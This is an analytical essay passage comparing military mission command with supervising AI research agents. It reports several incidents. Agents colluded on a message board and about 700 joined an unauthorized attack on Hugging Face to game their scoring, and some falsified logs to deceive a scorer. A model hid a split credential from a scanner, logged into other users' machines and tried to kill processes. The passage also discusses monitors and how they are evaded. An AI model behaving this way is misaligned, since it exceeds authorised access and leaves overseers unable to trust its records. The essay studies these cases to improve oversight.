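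Fifty responses to one event show how consistently the agent handles that event, but only many different events can show how well it reads intent in general. The copies can still reveal problems with the statement. If they split evenly between two readings, the statement is probably ambiguous and the director should rewrite it. If all fifty make the same mistake, the model is probably starting from a wrong assumption, and the director may need to contradict it explicitly.

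For a simpler everyday check, based on Leggatt's, the director can write twenty statements about what the project is for, half of them false, and have the agent mark each one true or false before it starts. The false statements need the most care because they separated the better teams from the worse in Leggatt's study. A good score shows that the agent has understood the intent, but not that it will act on it.

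The director should also respond to the invented events, then respond again a few weeks later without looking at the earlier answers. If the two sets of answers differ in one case out of five, no agent could match both in more than 80% of cases, and some of what looked like misreading was the director's own uncertainty about what the project was for.

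## What holds an officer, or an AI agent, to the intent

Ariel Sharon understood his orders at the Mitla Pass but still sent a column big enough for a battle into the pass. A subordinate who understands the intent may still abandon it when another course looks better and nobody is watching. Armies have several ways of making this less likely, most of which begin years before an officer receives the order. Only some of these methods have counterparts for AI research agents.

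### The bonds on an officer

Armies begin by selecting cadets through examinations, interviews and observation under strain, and they keep removing people afterwards. An American officer has usually served more than fifteen years under a succession of superiors who reported on him before he commands a battalion, so whoever gives him a mission has evidence of how he behaves, including in dull jobs. AI companies also select, by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one they prefer, and they can put each version through more situations in a day than an officer meets in a career. But the chosen version then works in every job, so a bad choice affects all of them, whereas promoting the wrong officer gives an army one bad battalion commander.

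Years of common schooling make officers predictable. Captains who have worked through the same map exercises mostly mean the same thing by "delay", so a colonel who has lost radio contact can make a fair guess at what they are doing. Schooling doesn't remove every difference, and some of Shattuck's officers disagreed about what "delay" meant. AI agents most resemble officers in this respect, because developers train them towards written standards of conduct.

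An officer shares his superior's risk, so their interests align without any appeal to his conscience. If the captain at the river lets the enemy through to the bridge, he strands his own company along with the brigade. An AI agent doesn't share risk in this way. When confidential work leaks, the people at the firm bear the loss.

Concern for his reputation and career helps hold an officer to the intent, because giving in to temptation could lose him what he has built up and still hopes for. But it can also pull him away from the intent. Stuart had a reputation to repair when he rode around the Union army, and Hitler made Rommel a field marshal for taking Tobruk, which encouraged the advance into Egypt that ended at El Alamein.

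An agent has no reputation of its own unless somebody keeps a record of its conduct. Praise and blame go to the model, and through it to the company. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes among its aims keeping OpenAI's "license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". That gives the people who train the agents a reason to train them well. An agent's nearest equivalent to a career is its training, in which a score strengthens whatever conduct earned it. That training has usually ended by the time a director gives the agent a job, and the agent works from the habits it formed. If the scores rewarded only results, the agent resembles an officer whose superiors promoted him for years without asking how he won his victories.

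Military law is for cases where the other bonds have failed. An American officer who wilfully disobeys a lawful order can go to prison, and the prospect deters others. Nobody can court-martial an AI agent, so the law applies only to the people who deploy the agent.

### Bunker's assessment of armed robots

In 2020 Robert Bunker, a researcher at the US Army War College, assessed whether an armed robot could satisfy each of the army's seven principles of mission command. He answered yes only for competence and risk acceptance. Viher (2020), a Croatian officer who reviewed the paper, explains that a machine can handle both by calculation, without emotion. Bunker answered "yes and no" for shared understanding, because a machine can share the logic of a situation but not its moral side. He gave the same answer for commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative, because a machine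 could manage them when the problem was mathematically well defined but would fall well behind people as the battlefield grew more complex. He answered no for mutual trust, because people build it over time from feeling and shared experience.

Bunker's *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020) calls mission command "solely meant for human-to-human C2", or command and control, according to the abstract printed in Small Wars Journal. Part of the argument is historical. Bunker wrote that "No military theorists imagined armed robot systems", according to a summary by AUSA, the army association that published the paper. This explains why the manuals discuss only people, but it doesn't show that a machine could not do what they require. In *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), Michael looked at the same principles and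 thought they suited the use of autonomous weapons.

The technical part of the argument quickly became outdated. Bunker's examples of machines beating people came from chess, go and poker, where the rules are fixed. Coding agents have since learned to work for hours on loosely worded requests, so software is no longer limited to problems that are "mathematically well defined". Bunker's other point, that machines don't understand honour, integrity or self-sacrifice, is harder to dismiss, because an officer relies on them when no one will find out what he or she did.

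### "Meaningful human command"

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) revise most of Bunker's verdicts upwards. They want to replace *meaningful human control*, a standard that diplomats and lawyers have proposed for autonomous weapons. The paper defines that standard as direct oversight by a human operator who can intervene in what the system does. They object that close supervision wastes the machine's autonomy and fails whenever the enemy jams the link. Under meaningful human *command*, the machine acts by itself within the bounds of a commander's intent, and the commander remains accountable. Devitt had used the phrase in 2023 for a narrower idea, modelled on patients' advance directives for medical care, in which a commander would specify beforehand what a weapon may do in particular situations.

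The new assessment changes all four of Bunker's mixed answers to yes, but qualifies two of them. A machine's part in shared understanding amounts to "functional confidence", and its initiative is "functionally bounded". The assessment keeps his answers on trust and risk and leaves out competence.

The revised verdicts rest largely on a story. A soldier is badly wounded, aircraft cannot reach him, and the commander sends him to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The commander picks the middle one of three routes the vehicle offers, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to notify him with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle confirms the mission in a backbrief. On the way it slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3%, and reports this. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7%. The vehicle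 reports the problem, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour at once. The commander hears about it partway through and approves.

This story can explain what the four researchers mean, but it can't show that a real machine would behave that way, because they chose the ending. The vehicle largely meets the conditions that armies set for departing from an order. The tree was new information, the commander was out of reach, the detour served the purpose, the vehicle tried to report before acting, and waiting might have killed the soldier.

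The general rule they draw from it is more worrying. They describe the vehicle as relaxing the commander's constraints because it had lost contact. A machine with that rule gains freedom whenever its messages fail, and Guderian showed in France what a subordinate can do when his superior hears nothing. The story also gives no threshold at which the vehicle would have stopped and waited. If the 7% came on top of the earlier slowdown, the delay was already about twice what the commander had allowed. The commander approved the decision afterward, when the casualty was stable and the detour was going well, so his approval is weak evidence that the decision was sound.

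Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have measured how well people understand machines, whereas machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". This is hard to reconcile with their changing Bunker's answer on shared understanding from "yes and no" to "yes". Their label for shared understanding, "functional confidence", describes what the commander feels about the vehicle after seeing it perform, so it fits better as their substitute for trust. Their case is stronger for mission orders, since a machine can clearly accept a result to reach and choose a route to it.

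They also warn against seeing bonds that don't exist. In another invented example, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its reward function makes it favor familiar data when it chooses which beacon to follow. The soldiers start treating it like the platoon's dog. A director could make the same mistake about an agent that has been polite and dutiful for a month.

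Mutual trust is still a "no" in both assessments. This is a serious gap if Ben Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, was right when he told a conference that "mission command really is a management of trust", as C4ISRNET reported. But officers who trust their superiors to support them after an honest mistake report their mistakes, and an agent could have the same habit if its training never scored a concealed failure above an admitted one. If the judge in training misses concealed failures, the company teaches its agents the lesson that Sponeck's trial taught German officers.

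### The developers' documents as schooling

In a post on its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI describes a chain of command for instructions. Each instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the "letter and spirit" of the higher one. If a user asks for help with a bomb, for example, a safety boundary outranks the request. Where an instruction leaves things out, an agent should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling its side effects. Under the Model Spec, agents should also keep to a scope agreed in advance, which covers what they may pursue, what side effects they may cause and when they must pause for approval.

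Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, reads like an essay addressed to the model. It asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to stay within what its principals have asked for and authorised. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid waiting, such as asking a question and continuing with reversible work in the meantime. If it sees no way to do a task as specified, it should say so rather than bypass a safeguard. The constitution puts human oversight ahead of Claude's other values, but lets Claude decline work it finds wrong, as long as it does so openly.

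Both companies want judgement within limits, as *Truppenführung* did, and both want the agent to ask before doing anything drastic. Anthropic relies more on explaining its reasons, and OpenAI on ranking who may give instructions. A ranking should help with the problem in the NanoGPT episode, where the model followed a public website's rules over its own staff's, because under a ranking, text the agent comes across while working has no authority of its own.

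A cadet's education takes more than a field manual. Instructors watch him apply the manual for months, argue with him about it, and can fail him. Like the manual, the AI companies' documents describe intended behaviour, but training determines what an agent actually learns, and that can differ from the documents without anybody noticing until the agent is at work.

### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

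In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. Each agent had to break into a practice program using one specified weakness, and its instructions made clear that other methods would not count. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken that way. Many agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some found a way to contact other agents, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other.

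Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They mainly hoped to learn how the test would score them, so that they could pass off cheating as honest work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

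The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined anyway, because it would help the others' research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing soon took part. At least one refused after concluding that the activity was malicious.

The agents were also disciplined, in a way. They took assignments from a few coordinators, one of which issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. They had words for asking others to hold off and for vetoing a plan, and they often complied when others used them. One agent that had come across somebody's access credentials checked whether it was allowed to use them, but it consulted the wrong source, the board, and found no prohibition there.

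Some agents even risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to get information for the rest. "We should obey collective," one reasoned. Bunker thought machines had no grasp of self-sacrifice, and these agents may not have had one either. Several believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing, so they were giving up little. Still, they showed something like loyalty to comrades, and it bound them to one another instead of to OpenAI. Armies have this problem too, because the closeness that keeps a platoon in its trench can also keep it quiet about a crime. But the law and their careers give soldiers reasons to speak up, and these agents had nothing comparable.

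At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small trials. They were trying to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". That is somewhat reassuring, but the false entries would still mislead a director who relies on those records.

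How much this shows about the training developers give their models depends on which model did what. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model OpenAI never meant to release. The Model Spec covers the models behind OpenAI's products, so it isn't clear how much of that training this model had received. The other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public was already using. They joined in too, though OpenAI had switched off the extra filters that normally block hacking requests. Their behavior is therefore better evidence that product training alone did not hold agents to the intent. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which may explain why they accepted assignments so readily.

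The investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. This may partly explain the more charitable interpretations of the agents' goals.

### Sixteen agents, one opinion

Copies of one model have identical training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a director runs sixteen agents, and each has a 10% chance of misreading a limit. If their errors are independent, there is an 81% chance that at least one gets it wrong, but only about a six-in-a-million chance that more than half do. The director will probably see one or two reports that don't fit the others, and can ask why. If the errors are perfectly shared, there is a 10% chance that all sixteen get it wrong.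 The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but in the second the director never sees a disagreement that could be a warning, and a vote among the agents doesn't help.

Real copies fall somewhere in between. Statisticians measure how far such judgements move together by a correlation, *ρ*, and *n* of them carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the verdicts of 1,200 agents are worth about ten.

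The Hugging Face agents shared a model, but they also talked to each other, and recruiters pressed reluctant agents to keep promises, so nobody can separate the effect of shared training from the effect of persuasion. Some copies of the model hesitated, some ignored other agents' requests to hold off, and at least one refused. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went along with the majority, but it came from the same company, which probably trained it in similar ways. A director who wants a second opinion on what a limit means would do better to ask a model from another developer, or a person.

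Officers share errors as well. Before 1914 the French army taught its officers to value attacking above almost everything else, and in August of that year they led their men into machine-gun fire all along the frontier. But officers differ in age, temperament and experience, and some of them dug in. An army also corrects a shared error slowly, one officer at a time. A company that finds a misreading in one copy of a model has probably found it in every copy, and can retrain the model and replace them all together. Having identical subordinates is therefore an advantage when testers can find an error before it does harm.

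### Good conduct under test

Armies know that soldiers polish their boots for an inspection, but they also see how an officer behaves over years of exercises, in bad weather and eventually in war. An AI company has to judge a model mostly from tests, and the model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

Passing tests does little to settle this worry. Suppose a director thinks there is a one in ten chance that an agent keeps within its limits only when it recognises a test. If the agent passes 300 tests, the chance is still one in ten if such an agent would have recognised them all, because a reliable agent would also have passed. If such an agent would fail to recognise one test in a thousand, and misbehave on it, 300 passes lower the chance only to about 8%. If it would fail to recognise one in ten, 300 passes almost rule it out. How closely the tests resemble real work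 therefore matters more than how many there are.

The agents at OpenAI did know that they were in a test. They read the designers' paper to find out how they would be graded, wrongly concluded that a scorer would read through their actions, and put great effort into appearing to have followed the rules. In effect, they pursued the scorer's approval instead of the purpose of the exercise.

In July, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and set many of them tasks that nobody could do, so one could argue that their bad conduct is weak evidence about ordinary work. But impossible tasks are normal in research. A director often asks a question that turns out to have no answer, and usually can't warn the agent beforehand, so an agent that starts cheating when it gets stuck would get plenty of opportunities. OpenAI has also found that its models remember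 instructions less well as a run goes on, so a two-hour test can't establish how an agent will behave on a two-day job.

### Delegating to agents with different values

Still, a director doesn't have to wait for an agent with perfect values. Clients hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and patients trust doctors who spend less time on their case than the patients would like, because the expert's skill makes up for the difference. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2026), Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, try to work out exactly when this reasoning holds.

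They begin with someone willing to hand over any decision whatever. If the agent shares this person's values, the condition is what they call total trust. Whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity *X* to be at least *t*, she must expect the same:

E[*X* | the agent expects at least *t*] ≥ *t*.

If values may differ too, she must agree with the agent's preference between any two acts once she knows what it believes and wants. If she would still disagree about even one pair, that pair might be the next decision, and she would regret having delegated it. Hardly any subordinate, human or artificial, could meet this condition for every decision.

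The condition is much weaker when she delegates only one kind of decision. Their example is a bet on rain. She thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The agent will state either 60% or 40%, and she knows these estimates are far too cautious, because it always rains when the agent states 60% and never rains when it states 40%. Suppose a bet that pays 1 if it rains costs 0.55. She would decline it on her own, but the agent accepts on the days it states 60% and wins 0.45 each time. If the bet costs 0.90, the agent always declines, even on days when she would accept if she knew its estimate. She would also have declined without the agent, so she loses nothing by delegating. At any price, she does at least as well by letting the agent decide, although she often disagrees with it.

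The same holds for an agent whose values differ somewhat from the director's. Suppose that in 8 cases out of 100 it chooses the flashier of two experiments when the director would prefer the duller one, and that it otherwise chooses well. If a busy director who decides in thirty seconds gets 70 out of 100 right, letting the agent choose is still better, because it gets 92 right.

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both sides weigh expected results consistently, and they admit that neural networks may not. Another part of their framework, which they call *reach*, matters more for research agents. A capable agent has options that people lack and gets into situations they would never face. So the director has to compare how well people would handle the problems they would meet with how well the agent would handle its own. Greater reach can make a slightly misaligned agent worth using, because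 it gets to better opportunities, but it can also make delegation a bad choice. OpenAI delegated the question of how to break into a practice program. Because of what the agents could reach, they also ended up deciding whether to break into a real company, which nobody had thought of delegating.

In the example of the two experiments, delegating to the agent gains the director 22 good choices in every hundred decisions. But the agent may also be able to open the reserved test questions. If it does so once in those hundred decisions, and replacing the questions sets the director back by the equivalent of 500 good choices, then delegating does more harm than good, even though the agent and the values are the same. Locking the questions away makes delegating worthwhile again.

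## How a commander keeps control after delegating

Locking up the reserved test questions removes one bad option, but the director still has to find out what the agent does with its other options. Armies that delegate have the same problem, and trust is only part of their answer. Under mission command, a superior exercises most control before the action starts and the rest at a few moments chosen in advance. All of this control takes up the superior's time, so the choice of moments matters.

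### Before the action

An American commander usually hears from a subordinate twice before an operation. Right after receiving the order, the subordinate gives a *confirmation brief*, repeating the purpose, the unit's task and how it fits with what the neighbouring units are doing. The commander can then catch a misheard order. Once the subordinate has a plan, they give a *backbrief* explaining how the unit will carry out the task, and the commander can catch a plan that doesn't follow from the purpose.

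At the river, the captain might tell the brigade commander that he will put two platoons on the low hill and one at the mill, and cross the bridge behind the last vehicle. The commander asks who will guard the bridge that afternoon, since supply columns need it the next day. The captain hasn't thought of that. The conversation takes five minutes, and the plan is still the captain's, because the commander pointed out a gap without changing where the platoons would go.

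A backbrief covers only the plan. The company commanders in Shattuck's study had all briefed their orders back, but their decisions matched their superior's only a third to half of the time once events departed from the plan. Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* recommends a longer exercise. The unit's second-in-command writes three to five reports of events that block the plan or bring unexpected success. The commander and each subordinate reason aloud about the reports separately, on video, and then watch the tapes together. The second-in-command points out where their reasoning differs, for instance because one of them relies too much on the written order. Shattuck predicted a dramatic improvement. The studies described earlier offer only indirect support. Orvis and colleagues found that an hour of "what if" questions brought soldiers' answers closer to their leader's.

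A research director can raise one or two such events in an agent's backbrief. In the truthfulness project, the director might ask what the agent will do if the saved copy of the model won't load. An agent can repeat the purpose by copying it, so the useful questions are about things the statement doesn't contain, such as which result would make the agent give up its plan.

In a rehearsal, several units go through the plan together, on the ground or over a map. This exposes conflicts that separate backbriefs would miss, such as two companies planning to cross the same bridge at 11:45. Agents can rehearse more realistically than soldiers. The director can let them run the real plan for an hour in a sealed copy of the project, on 1% of the data, and see which files they open and whether they overwrite each other's results. This would not catch an agent that behaves better when it recognises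 a test.

### What the commander must hear at once

The commander also keeps a short list of facts to be told immediately because a decision depends on them. American officers call this list the *commander's critical information requirements*. At the river, it might include damage to the bridge, enemy engineers on the west road, and the company falling below half strength. Other news can wait for the regular report, and the commander changes the list as the operation goes on.

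An item belongs on the list of things to report if it would change what the commander does. Moshe Dayan's orders in the 1956 Sinai campaign, which he describes in a passage Shattuck quotes, made this list too short. A unit commander was to reach the Suez Canal in 48 hours, keep signalling his advances, and not ask for more men or vehicles. Dayan would know how far each brigade had got, but not which of them was free to help another. Once, a whole brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later called his army's "capacity for misadventure" limitless.

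For the truthfulness project, the list might include a fault in the data, a refused request for access, any contact with a computer outside the project, and the use of half the computing time without a result. A log at the edge of the network and a meter on the computing account can alert the director to the last two even if the agent doesn't report them.

A change of plan can be hard to interpret. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that reorders a force's priorities as events unfold. The system may have received new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and the commander sees the same new list of priorities in both cases. *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) raises concerns about the second case, using the phrase "insubordination by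 algorithm" for a system that exceeds its commander's intent by doing something nobody anticipated. But nobody anticipated Balck's attack at Martelange either, and it served the intent. The director can more easily tell a justified change from a misreading if the agent has to report the new fact behind each change and where it found it. Checking one fact takes a minute or two, while working out from the log why an agent changed its plan could take an afternoon.

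### Decisions the commander keeps

A reserved decision, such as whether to destroy the bridge, gives the commander control only if he is ready to make it when it comes up. Staffs therefore work out beforehand when that will probably be, what the commander will need to know, and what the subordinate should do if no answer arrives. A director can also withhold something the agent needs, such as the password to the test questions, so that it has to ask. The NanoGPT episode is a reason not to rely on withholding access alone.

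Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise when a system becomes more reliable, but also when the people approving its requests stop thinking about them. A director who has approved 200 requests in a row can't tell from that number which has happened. Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them, but leave testing how well people supervise such systems to later research. A director could test their own supervision by having a colleague slip in ten requests that deserve refusal. If the director approves four, they are catching only about six bad requests in ten.

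### Changing the order, or the officer

When the situation changes, a commander can send a *fragmentary order*, which contains only the changes to the original order. If the brigade now has to be across by ten, two sentences are enough, and the ban on blowing up the bridge still applies. A captain can take in two sentences during a fight, but he must remember the rest of the order, and the change has to reach him in time. In September 1914, German wireless messages took eight to twelve hours to get through, according to *The Field Artillery Journal* (1922), so Kluck was receiving instructions for positions he had already left.

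With AI research agents, the short form is probably a mistake. A long message is easy to send, models tend to lose track of instructions during long runs, and Laban and colleagues found that they do much worse when instructions arrive in pieces. It is safer to resend the whole statement with the change at the top and remove the old version from the project's files. The new statement also has to reach every agent that the first agent started. Each can reply with a one-line backbrief on what it will now do differently.

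As a last resort, a superior can relieve an officer of command and give the mission to somebody else. By his own count, the French commander Joseph Joffre removed two army commanders, ten corps commanders and 38 division commanders in the first months of the First World War, according to HistoryNet. He removed some for being too pessimistic or too ready to challenge his orders, and some without good reason. The Germans dismissed more than 30 generals in 1914, but Kluck kept his army until shrapnel wounded him the following March. Joffre's admirers say his army fought better under the new commanders, but dismissing pessimists also gives the remaining officers a reason to withhold bad news.

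A director can relieve an agent in seconds on suspicion alone, because nobody's career is at stake. But replacing an agent changes less than replacing a general. A copy of the same model has the same habits, and a replacement that works from the first agent's notes may repeat its mistakes. The director also has to cancel the first agent's passwords and stop any agents it started. If the fault lies in the model, only a different model or more training will help.

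### The directed telescope

Most of these devices rely on what the subordinate chooses to report. A commander can get around this by sending a trusted observer to look at one part of the force and report back outside the normal chain of command, a practice the historian Martin van Creveld called the *directed telescope*. *The Directed Telescope* (Griffin, 1985) traces the practice from Alexander the Great's young staff officers to the twentieth century.

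Napoleon thought his generals' regular reports lacked detail, and they often left out morale or were biased, so he sent his aides to check. He told one aide, Lebrun, to visit a single corps and report on its infantry, guns, wagons and hospitals, and on the rumours going round. Helmuth von Moltke the elder attached staff officers to the Prussian field armies, and they wrote to him privately alongside the official reports. In the First World War, George Marshall, then a colonel, sent young officers forward with the attacking American divisions. Each carried six pigeons to release at fixed hours with the position of the front line.

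Marshall's officers mostly just observed, but some commanders gave theirs a larger role. Before the battle of Petersburg, Grant told his aides to question him freely until they knew what he would want in every contingency, so that they could go to the critical points of the line, explain his views to the commanders there, and urge them to act at once. Joffre's liaison officers were mostly captains and majors, and many generals lost their commands after one of these officers reported unfavourably on them. Griffin still thinks the French system was useful, but a general who knows that a captain's report could end his career will be careful about what the captain sees.

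### Hentsch's mission to the Marne

By 8 September 1914 the younger Moltke had heard nothing for two days from the two armies on his right wing, Kluck's First and Bülow's Second. He was in Luxembourg, more than 150 miles from Kluck's army, and British troops were moving into the gap between the two armies. Moltke sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, a section head on his staff, to visit five armies by car, a round trip of about 400 miles. He gave Hentsch his instructions verbally.

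What Moltke told Hentsch is still in doubt. An inquiry in 1917, whose findings *The Field Artillery Journal* printed in translation, concluded that Hentsch was to bring back a clear picture of the situation. If a retreat had already begun on the right wing, he was to direct it so that the gap closed, and he could give orders in Moltke's name only in that case. Hentsch remembered wider powers. Edmonds, in *The Hentsch Inquiry*, a 2024 reprint, quotes him as writing that he was to order the retreat of the whole army "in case of necessity". By his account, he could order a retreat that had not already begun if he thought it necessary.

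Sonnenberger (2014), in *Mission Command During the War of Movement in World War I*, reconstructs Hentsch's visits. The first three armies he saw were confident. At Second Army that evening, the headquarters vehicles were parked ready to withdraw, and Bülow described his forces as burned to cinder. Hentsch told him that First Army could not defeat the French attack from Paris. Bülow suggested that First Army fall back alone to close the gap, but Hentsch doubted that it still could. They nevertheless concluded that Second Army could hold if Kluck's First Army withdrew eastward and joined it. The next morning, scouts reported that the enemy had moved further into the gap, and Bülow decided to retreat.

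By the time Hentsch reached First Army, its chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl, believed that it was about to get round the French flank. He wasn't worried about the British, who had been slow so far. Hentsch marked a line of retreat on Kuhl's map. When Kuhl objected, Hentsch told him that Second Army was burned to a cinder, and ordered the retreat in Moltke's name. He left out Bülow's view that Second Army could hold if First Army protected its flank. Kluck was a few metres away, and neither Kuhl nor Hentsch sent for him.

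In about a day, Hentsch learned the state of all five armies and got the two in danger to retreat together instead of separately, which could not have been done by wireless. But he passed on opinions as well as facts. He gave Bülow a gloomy view of First Army based on very little recent information, then gave Kuhl an incomplete account of Second Army. Neither army could quickly check what he said with the other.

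The inquiry cleared Hentsch because a retreat had begun before he used his authority. If Sonnenberger's account is right, Hentsch had helped to cause that retreat. It may have happened without him, though, because news of a French breakthrough came while he and Bülow were talking that evening, and Bülow pulled three corps back 15 to 20 kilometres. Historians still debate whether the armies could have stayed and won.

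Three days before, Hentsch had also weakened an order from Moltke. He brought Kluck the instruction to turn and face Paris, but when the staff asked about it, he told them there was no hurry. Kuhl took this as justification for continuing south. Edmonds saw nothing unusual in Hentsch's reply, because German staff officers had long explained their chief's orders and even given orders for him. But Hentsch and Kluck's staff had changed Moltke's decision in a conversation he took no part in.

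The safest remedy is to let observers report but not command. An observer who can only report can still mislead, but he cannot order an army to move. If he needs some authority to act, the superior should define it in writing and show the terms to the officers the observer visits. Those officers should also see his reports about them so they can correct any errors. A research director can apply the same rules to an AI system or a colleague who reviews the agents' work. The reviewer may stop an agent and must give the evidence for doing so, but only the director issues new instructions.

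### Imparting presence

A telescope lets a commander see distant events. Shattuck also recommends *imparting presence*, which means developing subordinates' decision-making until they respond as the commander would if he could see the situation through their eyes. Shattuck advises the commander to begin on the day he takes command, reward what he claims to value, set limits, and explain both his decisions and how he reached them. The commander should also keep checking that everyone means the same thing by the same words, and give more freedom to subordinates who have shown he can trust them with it.

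Shattuck's own experiment only weakly supports the idea that time together helps, since officers who had served longer under their commander did not match him noticeably more often. Perhaps it helps only if the commander uses it to explain himself. A captain who has learned to think exactly like his colonel will also share the colonel's blind spots.

For AI agents, the director can use the previously suggested record of past projects, as long as it gives the reasons for each decision and the options rejected. For example, a note that the team dropped an experiment because its result would not have changed anybody's mind would help an agent judge its own ideas. Getting to know the agents individually is harder, because some of what the director learns about when to trust one model will not apply to the next release.

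### When the commander can see everything

The opposite failure is to keep control by directing everything, which each improvement in communications has made easier. In the First World War, the field telephone connected British headquarters to units in the line. The British general J. F. C. Fuller, whom Griffin quotes, remembered officers from battalion to army command sitting in telephone boxes, "talking, talking, talking in place of leading, leading, leading". Commanders had to stay near the telephone, so fewer of them saw the fighting. On the first day of the Somme in 1916, the British lost nearly 60,000 men, and headquarters took days to realise how bad the defeat was. Griffin blames the lack of trusted observers. The plan was also bad, but an observer might have shown the generals that sooner.

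In Vietnam, an American captain in a firefight might have his battalion commander circling overhead in a helicopter, the brigade commander above him, and sometimes a general higher still, all able to talk to the captain by radio. They could help, because they saw more from the air than a company could in thick jungle, and they controlled the artillery and the helicopters that evacuated the wounded. But they couldn't see under the trees, and the captain had to answer their questions while fighting. A captain who expects instructions from above also has good reason to wait for them.

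Shattuck writes that the American military tended to centralise decisions in the 1970s. He names the failed 1980 attempt to rescue hostages from Iran as one of the events that persuaded it to give more power to commanders on the scene. The phrase "commander's intent" entered the army's main manual in 1982.

Some American officers now expect AI to revive the problem of senior commanders taking over their subordinates' decisions. The US Army's Transformation and Training Command has published summaries of student papers on the subject. Captain Stephanie Albanese argued in 2025 that if AI gives every level of command the same picture at once, senior commanders will see little need to leave decisions to subordinates. Major Salvatore Corrado warned the same year that generals who watch live data feel compelled to step in when a subordinate does something slightly unexpected, and that subordinates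 then lose trust and get out of the habit of deciding. Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald was more hopeful, because a shared picture also lets subordinates act on their own while knowing what everyone else is doing. These are arguments rather than measurements. The technology allows both outcomes, and which one an army gets depends on how its generals respond when they see something unexpected.

A research director can see far more than a colonel in a helicopter, since the record includes every command an agent runs. Correcting each odd step, though tempting, would use up the time delegation was supposed to save, and models handle piecemeal instructions badly. Reading the record closely without interrupting does much less harm. The director can save comments for the next planned check, unless the agent is about to break a limit.

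### OpenAI's session monitor

OpenAI changed how it monitored its long-running model after the incidents described earlier in this report. When the model tried to get other systems' private solutions, it got past a scanner by splitting an access credential in two, disguising the pieces and joining them only when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI concluded that it needed to check what a whole sequence of actions was working towards, as well as each single action.

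The company therefore built a monitor that reviews the entire session as it develops for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and lets the model continue if it was a false alarm. It has less power than Hentsch, because it can stop the work but can't redirect it.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity, but it didn't publish a catch rate. The replays came from incidents OpenAI had already found, so they test the safeguards better against old failures than against new ones. The model also didn't always try the same thing again in the replays.

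OpenAI described three of the missed cases:

- The model started a second coding agent with a risky option switched on, in order to reach a project-management tool. It could have reached the tool without that option.
- It noticed that something it had been using was missing, and began logging in to its user's other machines for no good reason. It also tried machines belonging to other employees, without success.
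- Its commands kept hanging, so it issued one that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out and never ran.

Two of these were harmless partly because the attempt failed. A director who wants early warning should care more about what the model was trying to do than about what happened, just as it is unfair to judge François by whether the Russians happened to move.

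OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored limited access. This is encouraging for limited internal use, but the period was short and OpenAI could report only what it noticed.

Pausing can also teach users to ignore the monitor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 sessions in 1,000 contain a real violation, and the monitor catches 90% of them but wrongly pauses 2% of the others. Users will see about 24 pauses, of which four or five are for real violations. After a dozen false alarms, many people would click "continue" without looking. OpenAI's efforts to interrupt people less are therefore sensible, as long as it keeps measuring what the monitor misses.

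An AI monitor may also be too sympathetic, as GPT-5.6 Sol often was when reading the Hugging Face transcripts. A director should therefore read some sessions personally, including some that the monitor passed.

### Six backbriefs a day

Suppose, for illustration, that a director spends an hour a day on six ten-minute backbriefs. In August OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 agent-hours. At that ratio, each backbrief would cover about 4 agent-hours. At ten times that ratio, each would cover about 41. To keep covering 4 agent-hours at a time, the director would need about sixty backbriefs, which would take ten hours a day.

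A backbrief is still useful before a 41-hour job, and in one way more useful than before a shorter one. It can reveal that the agent has the wrong purpose, is using the wrong question set, plans to retrain a model that other teams rely on, or has overlooked a limit. Mistakes like these would spoil everything that follows, so the same ten-minute backbrief now protects ten times as much work.

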